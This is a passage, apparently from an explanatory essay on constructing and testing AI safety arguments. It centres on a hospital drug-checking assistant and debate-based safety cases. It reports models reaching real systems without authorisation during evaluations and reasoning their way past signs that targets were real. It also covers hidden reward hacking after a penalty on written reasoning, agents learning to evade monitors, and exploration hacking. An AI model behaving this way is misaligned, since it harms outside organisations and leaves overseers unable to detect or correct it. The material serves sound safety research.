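A premise in a safety argument is essential if the guarantee no longer follows without it. The author can check this by supposing that the premise is false and working through the argument again. For the hospital's assistant, the premise that the test questions resemble the real ones is essential, because otherwise the error rate from the tests doesn't apply to the wards. A premise about the length of the assistant's answers isn't essential, since longer answers than expected would hardly affect the safety property.

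Backups complicate the choice of assumptions. Suppose a separate program also checks each answer before a nurse sees it. If either the assistant or the checker can stop a dangerous answer on its own, the argument can still hold when one of them fails. But if both use the same copy of the reference list, an error in that copy could make both fail at once. The argument then depends on the copy being accurate, even if neither program's description mentions it.

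For the assumptions that matter, planners prepare signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that an assumption is weakening, such as the first question about a drug that the tests didn't include. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold. For example, the hospital could replace free typing with a menu of drug names. A hedging action prepares for failure, for example by keeping enough pharmacists on duty to switch the assistant off for a day. Dewar and colleagues add that a signpost must be unambiguous and "not the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead". That condition is harder to meet when the system being monitored can write misleading text.

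The most dangerous load-bearing assumptions are the ones nobody has written down. The MIRI dialogue quotes a blog post about companies that sent email from addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then a man registered the domain and began receiving the replies and returned messages, some of which contained bank statements. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 rested on the unstated assumption that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised when somebody mentioned it, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn.

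Dewar advises showing outsiders the list and telling them it contains all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites them to add one. He says a typical exercise finds one or two that the planners had missed, though he admits that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method prevents. Objections are another good source of assumptions. If an author answers one with "that can't happen, because the pharmacist would notice", then the assumption that the pharmacist would notice belongs on the list.

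### What twelve small doubts add up to

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, asks what someone should think of a valid argument's conclusion if they believe its premises but aren't sure of them. Adams and Levine state a theorem that gives part of the answer: if an argument is valid, the probability that its conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false.

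Take a safety argument with twelve assumptions, each 97% likely to be true. If they are independent, the probability that all twelve hold is

0.97¹² ≈ 0.69.

Without independence, the probability could be lower, but the theorem sets a floor:

1 − 12 × 0.03 = 0.64.

The floor applies if no two assumptions ever fail together, so that each fails in a different 3% of cases. At the other extreme, all twelve fail in the same 3% of cases, and the probability that they all hold is 0.97. Failures that occur together therefore raise the probability that every assumption on a list holds, although they lowered the probability of success with the seven keys, where one success would have been enough.

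In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 will lose" is 99.9% certain, as is the same statement about every other ticket. But the 1,000 statements can't all be true, so the floor is zero. So if a list of assumptions is long, it isn't enough for each one to be nearly certain. For twelve assumptions to have a floor of 99%, each needs a probability of about 99.92%. With each assumption at 97%, cutting the list from twelve to six raises the floor from 64% to 82%.

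The 0.64 is a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe, and the actual probability may be much higher. It has two parts:

P(safe) = P(safe | all hold) × P(all hold) + P(safe | some fail) × P(some fail).

The safety argument deals only with the first part. If its guarantee is absolute, P(safe | all hold) is 1, so P(safe) is at least 0.64. If the guarantee is probabilistic, the author also has to subtract the small bound e. The second part is rarely zero, because systems often stay safe when an assumption fails, for example when staff at the hospital use abbreviations that the assistant happens to understand. If the assumptions are independent and the system is still safe in 90% of the cases where at least one fails, the total is about 0.97. The safety argument contains no evidence for the 90%, so someone has to produce it separately.

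Even the lower bound depends on the reasoning being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability given that the theory, the model and the arithmetic are all correct. An estimate of one in a billion is suspect if one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake. Their test case is the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider.

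### The multiple-stage fallacy

A hostile reviewer could multiply the same twelve numbers and announce that the system has a 31% chance of disaster. This would be a version of the error that Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes. In its example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

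One mistake is to ignore the earlier stages when estimating the probability of passing a later one. The number for the fifth stage should be the probability that Trump passes it if he has already passed the first four, in which case he is a much stronger candidate than he looked in August. People find it hard to adjust enough for a success they are only imagining. Another mistake is to treat every stage as necessary. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight in Silver's sixth never took place.

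People also avoid extreme probabilities. If a reviewer is reluctant to go above 90% and gives that number to each of twelve assumptions, the product is 0.28, but if each is really 99.9% likely, the product is 0.99. A motivated skeptic can always split an assumption in two and ask for a number for each half. An author who states all twelve assumptions therefore appears to have a weaker argument than one who states three and leaves nine unstated, although both arguments depend on all twelve.

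Arbital quotes Yudkowsky as rejecting the whole method of multiplying stages as doomed. That goes too far for safety arguments. The rule

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

is a theorem, and the trouble comes from what people put into it. The numbers are also useful for comparing assumptions with each other. If eleven are at 99.9% and one is at 80%, the developer knows which one to work on, whatever the exact product is.

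### The hospital's 30,000 tests

Suppose the developer of the hospital assistant now runs 30,000 test questions and finds no confidently wrong answer about a dangerous pair. If the tests are independent, the 3/*n* rule puts the error rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

Meeting the hospital's yearly target requires a slightly lower rate, about 6.5 in 100,000. Showing this would take about 46,000 clean tests. More tests would close this gap, so it isn't the argument's main weakness.

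The argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the tests are independent. The developer may have written 300 questions and had a program reword each one 100 times. If the assistant treats all versions of a question alike, the developer has effectively run only 300 tests, and the upper bound is 1 in 100.

The other is that the test questions cover the kinds of question that staff ask. Suppose 2% of real questions are of a kind that the tests left out, such as questions about newly stocked drugs. The tests put no limit on the error rate for these, so the assistant might get every one of them wrong. The bound for all questions together becomes

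0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.02.

It has risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50. At that rate, the hospital's 200,000 answers a year could include about 4,000 mistakes, while the target allowed fewer than 20. The real number is probably far lower, since an assistant that knows most drugs well is unlikely to fail on every new one. But that is a judgement about how the assistant generalises, and it doesn't come from the 30,000 tests.

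Another 30,000 questions of the old kind would hardly change the result. But 600 tests on new drugs without an error would bound the error rate for those questions at 0.5%, and the bound for all questions would drop to about 2 in 10,000. Both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, since each has a 5% chance of being wrong. The developer first has to know which kind of question is missing from the tests, and a list of assumptions that outsiders have challenged can help identify it.

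The hospital could also remove the assumption, as hashing the password does. A simple program could pass the assistant only questions in which both drugs are on the list of tested ones, and send the rest to the pharmacist. The assistant would then decline another 2% of questions, which may still be within the limit of 1 in 20. The argument would instead assume that the program recognises drug names correctly, which a technician could test in an afternoon. The program wouldn't help with untested kinds of question that no simple rule can pick out, such as a familiar pair of drugs in a patient with an unusual disease.

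### Test environments that were connected to the internet

In 2026, a false assumption about test environments let AI models reach real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises that measure how well its Claude models can carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic ran them without its usual safeguards to see what the models themselves could do, which it says is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. But they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercises. In a few runs, models used it to gain unauthorised access to outside systems.

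Safety depended on the assumption that the environment was contained, and people can often check this kind of assumption in advance. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped to expose the problem sooner. The earliest case that Anthropic has found dates from January, but it began looking only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. "Appropriately contained" is also the sort of phrase that Yudkowsky warns about. Two companies would probably have found it harder to misunderstand "no machine in this exercise can open a connection to any address outside this list".

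In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that covers four incidents in seven runs and corrects an assumption in its first report. In July, the company had written that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. Its evidence was the models' written reasoning. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis.

In the most serious case, researchers edited the evidence shown to Claude Mythos 5 and restarted it from points in the record. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that its behaviour was reckless. A different model stopped when it recognised a real target, but in reruns from that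 point it usually continued.

Researchers later ran one of Anthropic's monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 record, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A safety argument that counted containment, the model's restraint and this monitor as three independent layers would have been wrong, since the false statement in the prompt probably affected all of them. Anthropic found, however, that the filters it ships with its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

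An assumption about training also failed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. Anthropic chose the version without those tasks because staff found it more usable, and although it did slightly worse on alignment tests, the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

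None of the tests before release included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Like the hospital's questions about new drugs, these runs were of an untested kind, so clean results on other tests put no limit on how often the model would act harmfully in them. Anthropic has since built simulated versions. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are hard to apply to real use, partly because the program that ran the tests was meant to provoke such actions, and partly because a model that decides it is in a simulation is correct in these tests. Anthropic says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

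Checking the network connection would not have prevented every incident of this sort. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. A safety argument for that test would have had to assume that the model would restrain itself or that something else could stop it in time.

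## What makes the links between assumptions and safety causal?

A causal link describes what would happen if somebody changed one part of a system and left the rest alone. Suppose the hospital's records show that the assistant makes fewer mistakes when staff type drug names in full. Those records don't establish that forbidding abbreviations would reduce mistakes, because they cover only what happened when staff typed as they liked.

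Here are some invented records for a year:

| Shift | Questions with full names | Mistakes | Questions with abbreviations | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Night | 10,000 | 9 | 90,000 | 81 |
| Both | 100,000 | 18 | 100,000 | 82 |

Abbreviated questions go wrong more than four times as often as questions with full names. But within each shift, both kinds have the same error rate, 1 in 10,000 by day and 9 in 10,000 by night. Night staff abbreviate because they are in a hurry, and they also ask about harder cases. If the computer accepted only full names, there would still be 100 mistakes a year.

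Statisticians write "do" for a change that somebody imposes:

P(mistake | full names) = 18 in 100,000

P(mistake | do(full names)) = 50 in 100,000

The first number describes the questions that happened to have full names, but a safety argument needs the second, which describes all questions after the hospital makes full names compulsory. The second number can be calculated from the table only because the records include the shift. If they didn't, the hospital could flip a coin for each ward computer to decide whether it requires full names, and compare the two groups.

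### Graphs and missing arrows

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For these records, it would be:

> night shift → abbreviations
>
> night shift → harder questions → mistakes

When the hospital makes full names compulsory, it removes the arrow from the shift to "abbreviations", because the shift no longer affects whether people abbreviate. The other arrows stay. Mistakes continue because there was no arrow from abbreviations to mistakes.

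A missing arrow in a causal graph is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out a direct effect, whereas an arrow only allows for one. A reviewer should therefore examine the missing arrows. For example, if a graph shows no connection between the assistant and its separate checking program, the author has overlooked the reference list they share.

An author can also use the graph to shorten the list of assumptions. If no path of arrows leads from some part of the system to the harm, the argument needs no assumption about that part. For example, hashing passwords cut the path from reading the password file to logging in.

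### Redesigning the hospital assistant

The same can be done for the hospital. In the new design, the language model no longer decides whether two drugs are safe together:

1. A nurse types a question.
2. The model picks out two drug names and shows them on the screen.
3. The nurse confirms the names or corrects them.
4. A simple program looks up the pair in a table that pharmacists have checked, and displays the entry. If the pair isn't there, the question goes to the pharmacist on duty.

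An answer can now be wrong because the table is wrong or because the program looked up the wrong drugs. Suppose the first happens in 2 of every 100,000 answers and the second in 5. Then

P(wrong answer) ≤ 2/100,000 + 5/100,000 = 7/100,000.

The sum is an upper limit whether or not the two kinds of error tend to occur together. The limit also depends on the lookup program working, which a technician can test.

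The argument from 30,000 tests depended on the assumption that the model is wrong no more often on staff questions than on test questions. The redesign removed that assumption, and what the model has learned about warfarin no longer matters. The redesign also added an assumption, that nurses notice a wrong name before they confirm it. The table's accuracy matters too, but a second pharmacist can check the table line by line against the reference list, which nobody can do with a trained model.

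The new assumption is easy to underestimate. The 5 in 100,000 might come from a model that picks a wrong name once in 1,000 questions and nurses who miss 1 in 20 of those errors. Nurses who press "confirm" forty times a day may stop reading after a few months. If they miss every error, the limit rises from 7 to 102 in 100,000. Some names, such as hydroxyzine and hydralazine, would also fool both the model and a tired nurse.

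Splitting the link in two, however, reduces the number of trials needed to test it. By the 3/*n* rule, showing directly that name errors stay below 5 in 100,000 would take 60,000 trials without an error. The hospital could instead measure the model's error rate on several thousand questions, then deliberately show staff some wrong names and count how many they miss. A few hundred wrong names would give a fair estimate of how often staff miss them, if the exercise is close enough to a normal shift.

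The table's error rate also has to be a rate per answer, because some pairs come up more often than others. If one entry in a table of 100,000 is wrong, and that pair makes up 1 in 1,000 questions, the entry produces 200 wrong answers a year.

The design doesn't quite meet the hospital's target. At a rate of 7 in 100,000, the hospital would expect 14 mistakes among its 200,000 answers. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of 20 or more is about 8%, above the 5% the hospital allowed. The true rate may be lower, since some errors produce a false alarm instead of a false "safe". If it isn't, cutting name errors from 5 to 4 in 100,000 would bring the chance down to about 2%.

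A menu of drug names would remove the last arrow from the model to the answer, but the hospital would then have a lookup program, which doesn't need a language model and can't help with a patient whose unusual disease changes the risk. Developers often want a system for what the model itself can do, and then the argument has to include a link from the training to the model.

### Training stories

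Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher now at Anthropic, proposed a format for this part of the argument. A training story is an account of how the developer expects training to go and what sort of model will come out of it. It has two main components, each with two parts:

| Component | Part | What the author has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Training goal | Specification | What kind of model the developer wants, including how it works inside |
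| Training goal | Desirability | Why any model of that kind would be safe and do the job well |
| Training rationale | Constraints | What the training forces to be true of the model, such as fitting the training data |
| Training rationale | Nudges | Why training would produce this kind of model and not another that also meets the constraints |

Hubinger's own example is a program that recognises pictures of cats. The developer wants a model that uses roughly the visual cues people use, such as the shape of the ears, and such a model is harmless because it has no aims of its own. The developer expects training to produce it because those cues are simple and fit the training pictures, and training tends to find simple solutions. Parts of this explanation could turn out false, and one did, since image networks often rely on cues that people don't use. The classifier may still be harmless, but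 the developer can no longer give the original reason for thinking so.

The desirability part requires every model that fits the description to be safe, not just the one the developer has in mind, so a vague description makes the argument harder to make. One proposal for advanced AI is to train systems in environments that reward cooperation. As a training story, it barely specifies a goal. A system could cooperate because it values the others or because cooperation currently benefits it. Both kinds would do well in training, and the proposal doesn't describe a mechanism that would keep the second kind cooperative later.

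The original hospital assistant has a similar problem. Its developer wants it to decline questions about drugs it has never seen, and trains it on examples of questions to decline. One model that fits these examples keeps track of which drugs it knows. Another declines when it sees a long name ending in "-mab", because most of the new drugs in the examples were antibodies. The two models behave identically on the training data, but the second answers confidently when the hospital stocks a new drug without such a name. The nudge is the developer's reason for expecting training to produce the first model, and it is usually the weakest part of the argument.

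One possible source of nudges is simplicity. An author can argue that the wanted model is simpler than its rivals, but then everything has to be right before training begins, because the argument provides no way to check progress. Another source is tools that inspect the model's internal workings, which can provide feedback during training. However, a developer who trains a model until the tool stops finding problems may get a model whose problems the tool can't detect.

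Hubinger also wants authors to work out what happens if part of the story is slightly wrong. A mistake about the cat classifier leads to mislabelled pictures, but a mistake about a system with access to the outside world could be much worse. A reviewer would want to know which links fail safely. The format helps little when the safety comes from outside the model, as with the pharmacists' table, or when the author has no account of how the model works.

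### Evaluating outputs, understanding cognition and relying on precedent

Nate Soares of MIRI starts from the developer's confidence instead. He imagines someone about to launch an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level ability or more, to carry out a task large enough to end the period of acute danger from AI. The developer is at least 50% confident that it will go well, and Soares asks where that confidence could come from. He sorts the answers into three groups and thinks all three are doomed for such a task, at least with current methods.

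If the AGI only writes plans, the developer might have people evaluate each plan before anyone acts on it. Soares replies that people can't judge plans of the necessary kind. If a plan includes instructions for making long strands of DNA that supposedly code for a factory that builds proteins, a reviewer would struggle to confirm that the strands do only that. A real plan also branches, because later steps depend on experiments that nobody has done yet. Approving "build a laboratory, run experiments and use the results" means trusting whatever the system decides along the way.

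Or the developer might understand the system's cognition well enough to know that it never considered anything harmful. Soares objects that developers train these systems rather than building them piece by piece, so they understand little of what goes on inside. He also expects many goals to give a capable system reasons to seek power or resist correction, so not knowing what it thinks is itself a reason for concern. He considers this the least convincing of his three negative verdicts.

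The remaining ground is heavy precedent, meaning that the system has done many similar tasks and its developers have trained out the problems. Soares knows of no task of the required size that has safe smaller versions to practise on. A system able to do the real task could probably tell when it was only practising, and a system with bad aims would have reason to behave well until the real task.

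These objections depend heavily on the task. Checking outputs works well for a pair of drugs in a table but is hopeless for a strand of DNA that nobody can interpret. Soares says his pessimism about precedent assumes that an early AGI could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He says he has trouble imagining a slower transition and isn't a good guide to one. If ability grows in smaller steps, each system provides some precedent for the next. But his point about practice doesn't depend on AGI, since Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents already raised the question of whether a model thought its surroundings were real.

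Soares read Hubinger's training stories as relying mostly on precedent, with the model as a black box that has behaved well so far. Hubinger firmly rejected this view, saying that understanding a model's cognition is probably the only plausible way to become highly confident that a training process is safe. Their views are closer than Soares supposed, though Soares expects the tools for understanding cognition to arrive too late or not at all. The training story format lets an author fill in "nudges" with either evidence from inside the model or a long record of good behaviour, so a reviewer should check which one the author used.

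### Testing a link in a trained model

Researchers can retrain a model with one thing changed, or ask it the same question a hundred times with one word changed. These experiments can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe how their safety team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious behaviour. In one case, a model seemed to be protecting itself, and the team traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. Self-protection and ambiguous instructions need different fixes, and researchers can't tell which is the cause by counting suspicious actions.

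An ablation removes a part to see what changes. Google DeepMind did this with whole stages of training. Its Gemini models first learn to predict large amounts of text (pretraining), then learn from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and later go through further stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, gave them supervised fine-tuning but none of the later stages, and compared them with the finished models. The tests covered dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a task in which the model had to speed up a program and could cheat the timer.

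The shortened training surprised the researchers by giving results very similar to those of the full training. An argument that credited Gemini's safety to reinforcement learning would therefore have rested on a weak link. The researchers limit the finding to Gemini and expect that it may change in later versions. Ablations can also miss a cause. If either of two training stages could produce a behaviour alone, removing only one changes nothing. So the result shows that the later stages weren't needed for these scores, but not that they had no effect on the model.

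Researchers can also ablate parts of a model, for example by switching off a group of its artificial neurons while it answers. This comes closest to testing a mechanism directly, but the intervention may change how the model reaches its answer. Researchers would then be studying a mechanism that doesn't operate in normal use.

To test some links, researchers deliberately train a model, called a model organism, to have a known flaw. Suppose a safety argument includes the step "if the model had a hidden bad aim, our audit would have found it". A clean audit of the real model can't test that step, so researchers audit a model with a planted aim. Say a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden aim, and the audit never raises false alarms. If the audit catches 90% of planted aims, a clean result should lower that estimate to about 1%. If it catches 20%, the estimate should fall only to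 about 8%. Anthropic (2025) includes model organism trials in its pilot risk report, where it asks whether deception could be distorting its picture of the model. Catch rates measured on planted flaws are probably too high, because those flaws may be easier to find than ones that training produces by accident.

### Three fixes that hid a flaw

Researchers can also use model organisms to test a remedy. When researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without warning the user, it began to misbehave in ways unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. This is known as emergent misalignment. Developers have proposed several remedies, and each assumes that the remedy causes the model to behave well. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three of them: mixing the bad training data with good data, adding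 good data afterwards, and rewriting the prompts in the bad data so that the behaviour looks acceptable.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The researchers then asked the model questions in matched pairs. None of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These conversations weren't about recipes, so the model had learned more than to poison fish dishes.

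With insecure code, the cue was an instruction to answer in the form of a Python program. The researchers asked eight open questions a hundred times each, with and without the cue, and repeated the training from several random starting points.

| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% good data mixed with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
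| The same mix | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 good examples after the insecure code | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Requests that ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

In the last row, the cue was a sentence about preparing materials for a class. A skeptic might suspect that this sentence would produce odd answers from any model, so the researchers also gave it to models they had trained on secure code. Those models gave almost no misaligned answers, which is evidence that the training data, and not just the strange prompt, caused the misalignment.

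The third remedy sometimes backfired. In one test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on innocuous facts that together match Hitler's biography. Without the remedy, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when the question had a certain format. The researchers then trained new models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which was meant to explain away the odd answers. Most of these models nearly always called themselves Hitler when given the instruction, and rarely or never without it. Some called themselves Hitler even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

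The remedies did reduce bad behaviour, and Dubiński and colleagues still consider them useful. Their experiments were small and artificial, and GPT-4o barely reacted to the sentence about teaching. The 10,000 good examples came close to working, although 0.41% would be about 40 times the hospital's limit. But the link a developer would probably write, "good data removes the bad behaviour", failed because in several of these models good data made the behaviour depend on a cue. A developer who tested without the cue would have seen clean results and concluded that the link held everywhere. The same doubt applies to the ablation of Gemini's training, because two models with equal scores can still differ in situations the tests didn't include.

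### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a different link failed. During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns its reward with a shortcut, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often mention a shortcut there before taking it, which warns anyone reading. In this run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

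The run was small and did not lead to a production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

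Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose in line with those features, to 126. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to about 80. Anyone judging by the vocabulary would have seen a great improvement.

A small graph shows what went wrong:

> tendency to take shortcuts → shortcuts
>
> tendency to take shortcuts → mentions in the reasoning

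A penalty on mentions can reduce them by weakening the tendency to take shortcuts, or by weakening the causal link between that tendency and the mentions, so that the model still takes shortcuts without mentioning them. It is therefore a mistake to assume that fewer mentions must mean a weaker tendency. Nobody at Google had planned the penalty, so no safety argument depended on it. But a developer who writes "we penalise every shortcut we see, so the model will stop taking them" is making the same mistaken assumption.

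Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, and there the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than further training alone, caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, because a reward that shortcuts can earn tends to encourage them with or without a penalty on the reasoning.

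### When a penalty teaches concealment

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives behind failures of this sort. An AI agent gets a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Let *R* be the reward, *K* the penalty and *d* the chance of detection. If breaking the rule raises the chance of success from *p* to *q*, it pays whenever

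(*q* − *p*)*R* > *dK*.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for succeeding at a task and loses 20 if a monitor catches it breaking the rules. It succeeds 50% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time outside them. An agent that keeps the rules averages 5 points. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, an agent that breaks them openly averages 9 − 6 = 3, so the penalty seems to work. But an agent that has learned to hide its violations, so that the monitor catches only 10%, averages 9 − 2 = 7. Training that rewards high scores favours this agent over both others.

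The link from "we penalise violations" to "fewer violations" therefore holds only if training doesn't lower *d*. More training creates more chances for that to happen, which is why Baum argues that it can make such a system less safe. A better monitor helps, but training then rewards the agent for evading it. Separate training in good behaviour may not be enough either, because an agent that can tell such training from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during that training. This resembles the cue-dependent behaviour that Dubiński and colleagues produced. The analysis shows what the rewards favour. A particular model may never discover the hidden violation during training, but a safety argument would need evidence of that.

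A developer can sometimes cut the arrow that creates the incentive. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the tenth step also reinforces the first nine, including any that set up a trick. Shah and Farquhar describe an alternative called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), in which later results don't feed back to earlier steps. Instead, an overseer approves each step according to how useful it looks for the future. The early steps of a trick then get no reward from its later success, so the argument doesn't have to assume that the overseer would detect the trick. Bengio and colleagues similarly train their predictor so that the consequences of its answers don't affect what it learns.

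MONA needs a different assumption, that the overseer won't approve harmful steps that look useful. It also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. And the agent isn't rewarded for a good plan whose benefits the overseer can't foresee, so the method loses some of the appeal of reinforcement learning.

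## What does an argument built on debate training look like?

Training can reward an agent for hiding its violations when the overseer seldom finds them. Debate training is meant to change this by rewarding a second AI for finding flaws in the agent's work. In the original proposal (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two copies of a model argue about a question. One gives an answer and defends it, the other attacks it, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, so both copies improve together, as a chess program does by playing against itself. The hope is that when both debaters are strong, being right is the easiest way to win.

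The judge can be much weaker than the debaters because the debaters narrow the question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. The critic objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first debater traces the function step by step, the critic disputes a step that calls a library, and the first debater cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

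### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can exploit this narrowing. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows the critic that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But the critic would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If the critic has to pick a range, it will probably pick one without a factor and lose. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it came up without prompting in early debate experiments.

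Brown-Cohen and colleagues' remedy, prover-estimator debate, makes the critic's job easier. The first debater, the prover, still breaks its claim into subclaims, but the critic, called the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The prover's reward depends on how wrong the estimate was.

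If one of ten subclaims is false and the estimator can't tell which, it can give each a 90% probability of being true. The prover can't locate the flaw either, so it will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the estimator spreads its doubt evenly again in the next round, its estimate there is off by about one point. So the estimator can win without finding the flaw, as long as the prover can't improve on its probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can compute such probabilities with effort comparable to the prover's. But their upper limit on that effort includes a factor that grows eightfold with each additional subclaim and passes a billion at ten, so the proof is reassuring only for claims that split into a few parts.

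### The research agent and the four claims

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* with this protocol in mind, before its proof was published. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that made it. The agent is slightly better than people at this work and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. It works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, does what would take one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. In the sketch, "honest" means only that the agent's answers are correct.

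| Claim | Support | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent has become good at the debate game | A proof that good play needs only limited computing, signs that training has levelled off, and otherwise hope | One debater gets further training alone and starts winning much more |
| 2. Good play implies that the agent is mostly honest | A theorem, plus untested assumptions about questions and judges | Well-trained debaters often win with wrong answers to questions whose answers are known |
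| 3. The agent will not become much less honest in deployment | A bound from learning theory, if the retraining works as planned | Errors stay above the limit even after retraining |
| 4. The setting tolerates some errors | Experts' threat modelling and a calculation | A test team sabotages a project with fewer bad actions than the developer assumed |

The first two claims amount to a training story with an asymptotic guarantee of honesty, which holds only if training gets close enough to the best possible play.

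### Claim 1: learning to play well

The argument needs the two debaters to be at an approximate equilibrium, where neither could win noticeably more by changing its policy. The developer has to show that such a pair of models can exist with realistic computing power, that training has converged, and that it has converged to an equilibrium rather than getting stuck elsewhere. A proof can establish the first point, and a flat reward curve is reasonable evidence for the second. For the third, the institute can cite only results about much simpler games.

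The institute's main worry here is exploration hacking, though it calls this ranking of dangers "mostly a hunch". A model might withhold a good counterargument throughout training to keep people from learning about it. Training can reward only what the model tries, so it never reinforces the counterargument. The reward still levels off, and training looks complete to the developer.

An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards in this way. Nobody at the institute knows how to get a robust one, but they have ideas. A developer could let a trusted model attempt each debate many times and keep the best attempt, which gives a minimum for what the agent should be able to find. Or it could keep the prover fixed and train the estimator harder. If the prover already plays as well as possible, a stronger opponent shouldn't reduce its reward much. This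 approach is appealing because the developer can look for unclaimed reward instead of having to define scheming, which is a vague notion. But if the judge is easy to fool, debaters that explore more will find more ways to fool it, so claim 1 is worth little without claim 2.

### Claim 2: from good play to correct answers

People can't check most of the agent's answers directly, so the sketch compares them with those of an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. A real debate follows only one branch, but it can be evidence about the result of the full process, just as one game of Go between strong players, out of countless possible games, is evidence about which side had the better position. Claim 2 holds only if the debate gives nearly the same answers as the full process and the full process is right.

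Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers the first part. Let *d* be the depth of the debate and ρ a number that measures how fragile its arguments are. The theorem assumes that the prover can answer every subquestion that comes up and that the arguments are stable. If each of these assumptions fails for at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions, and the debaters are at least that close to equilibrium, then

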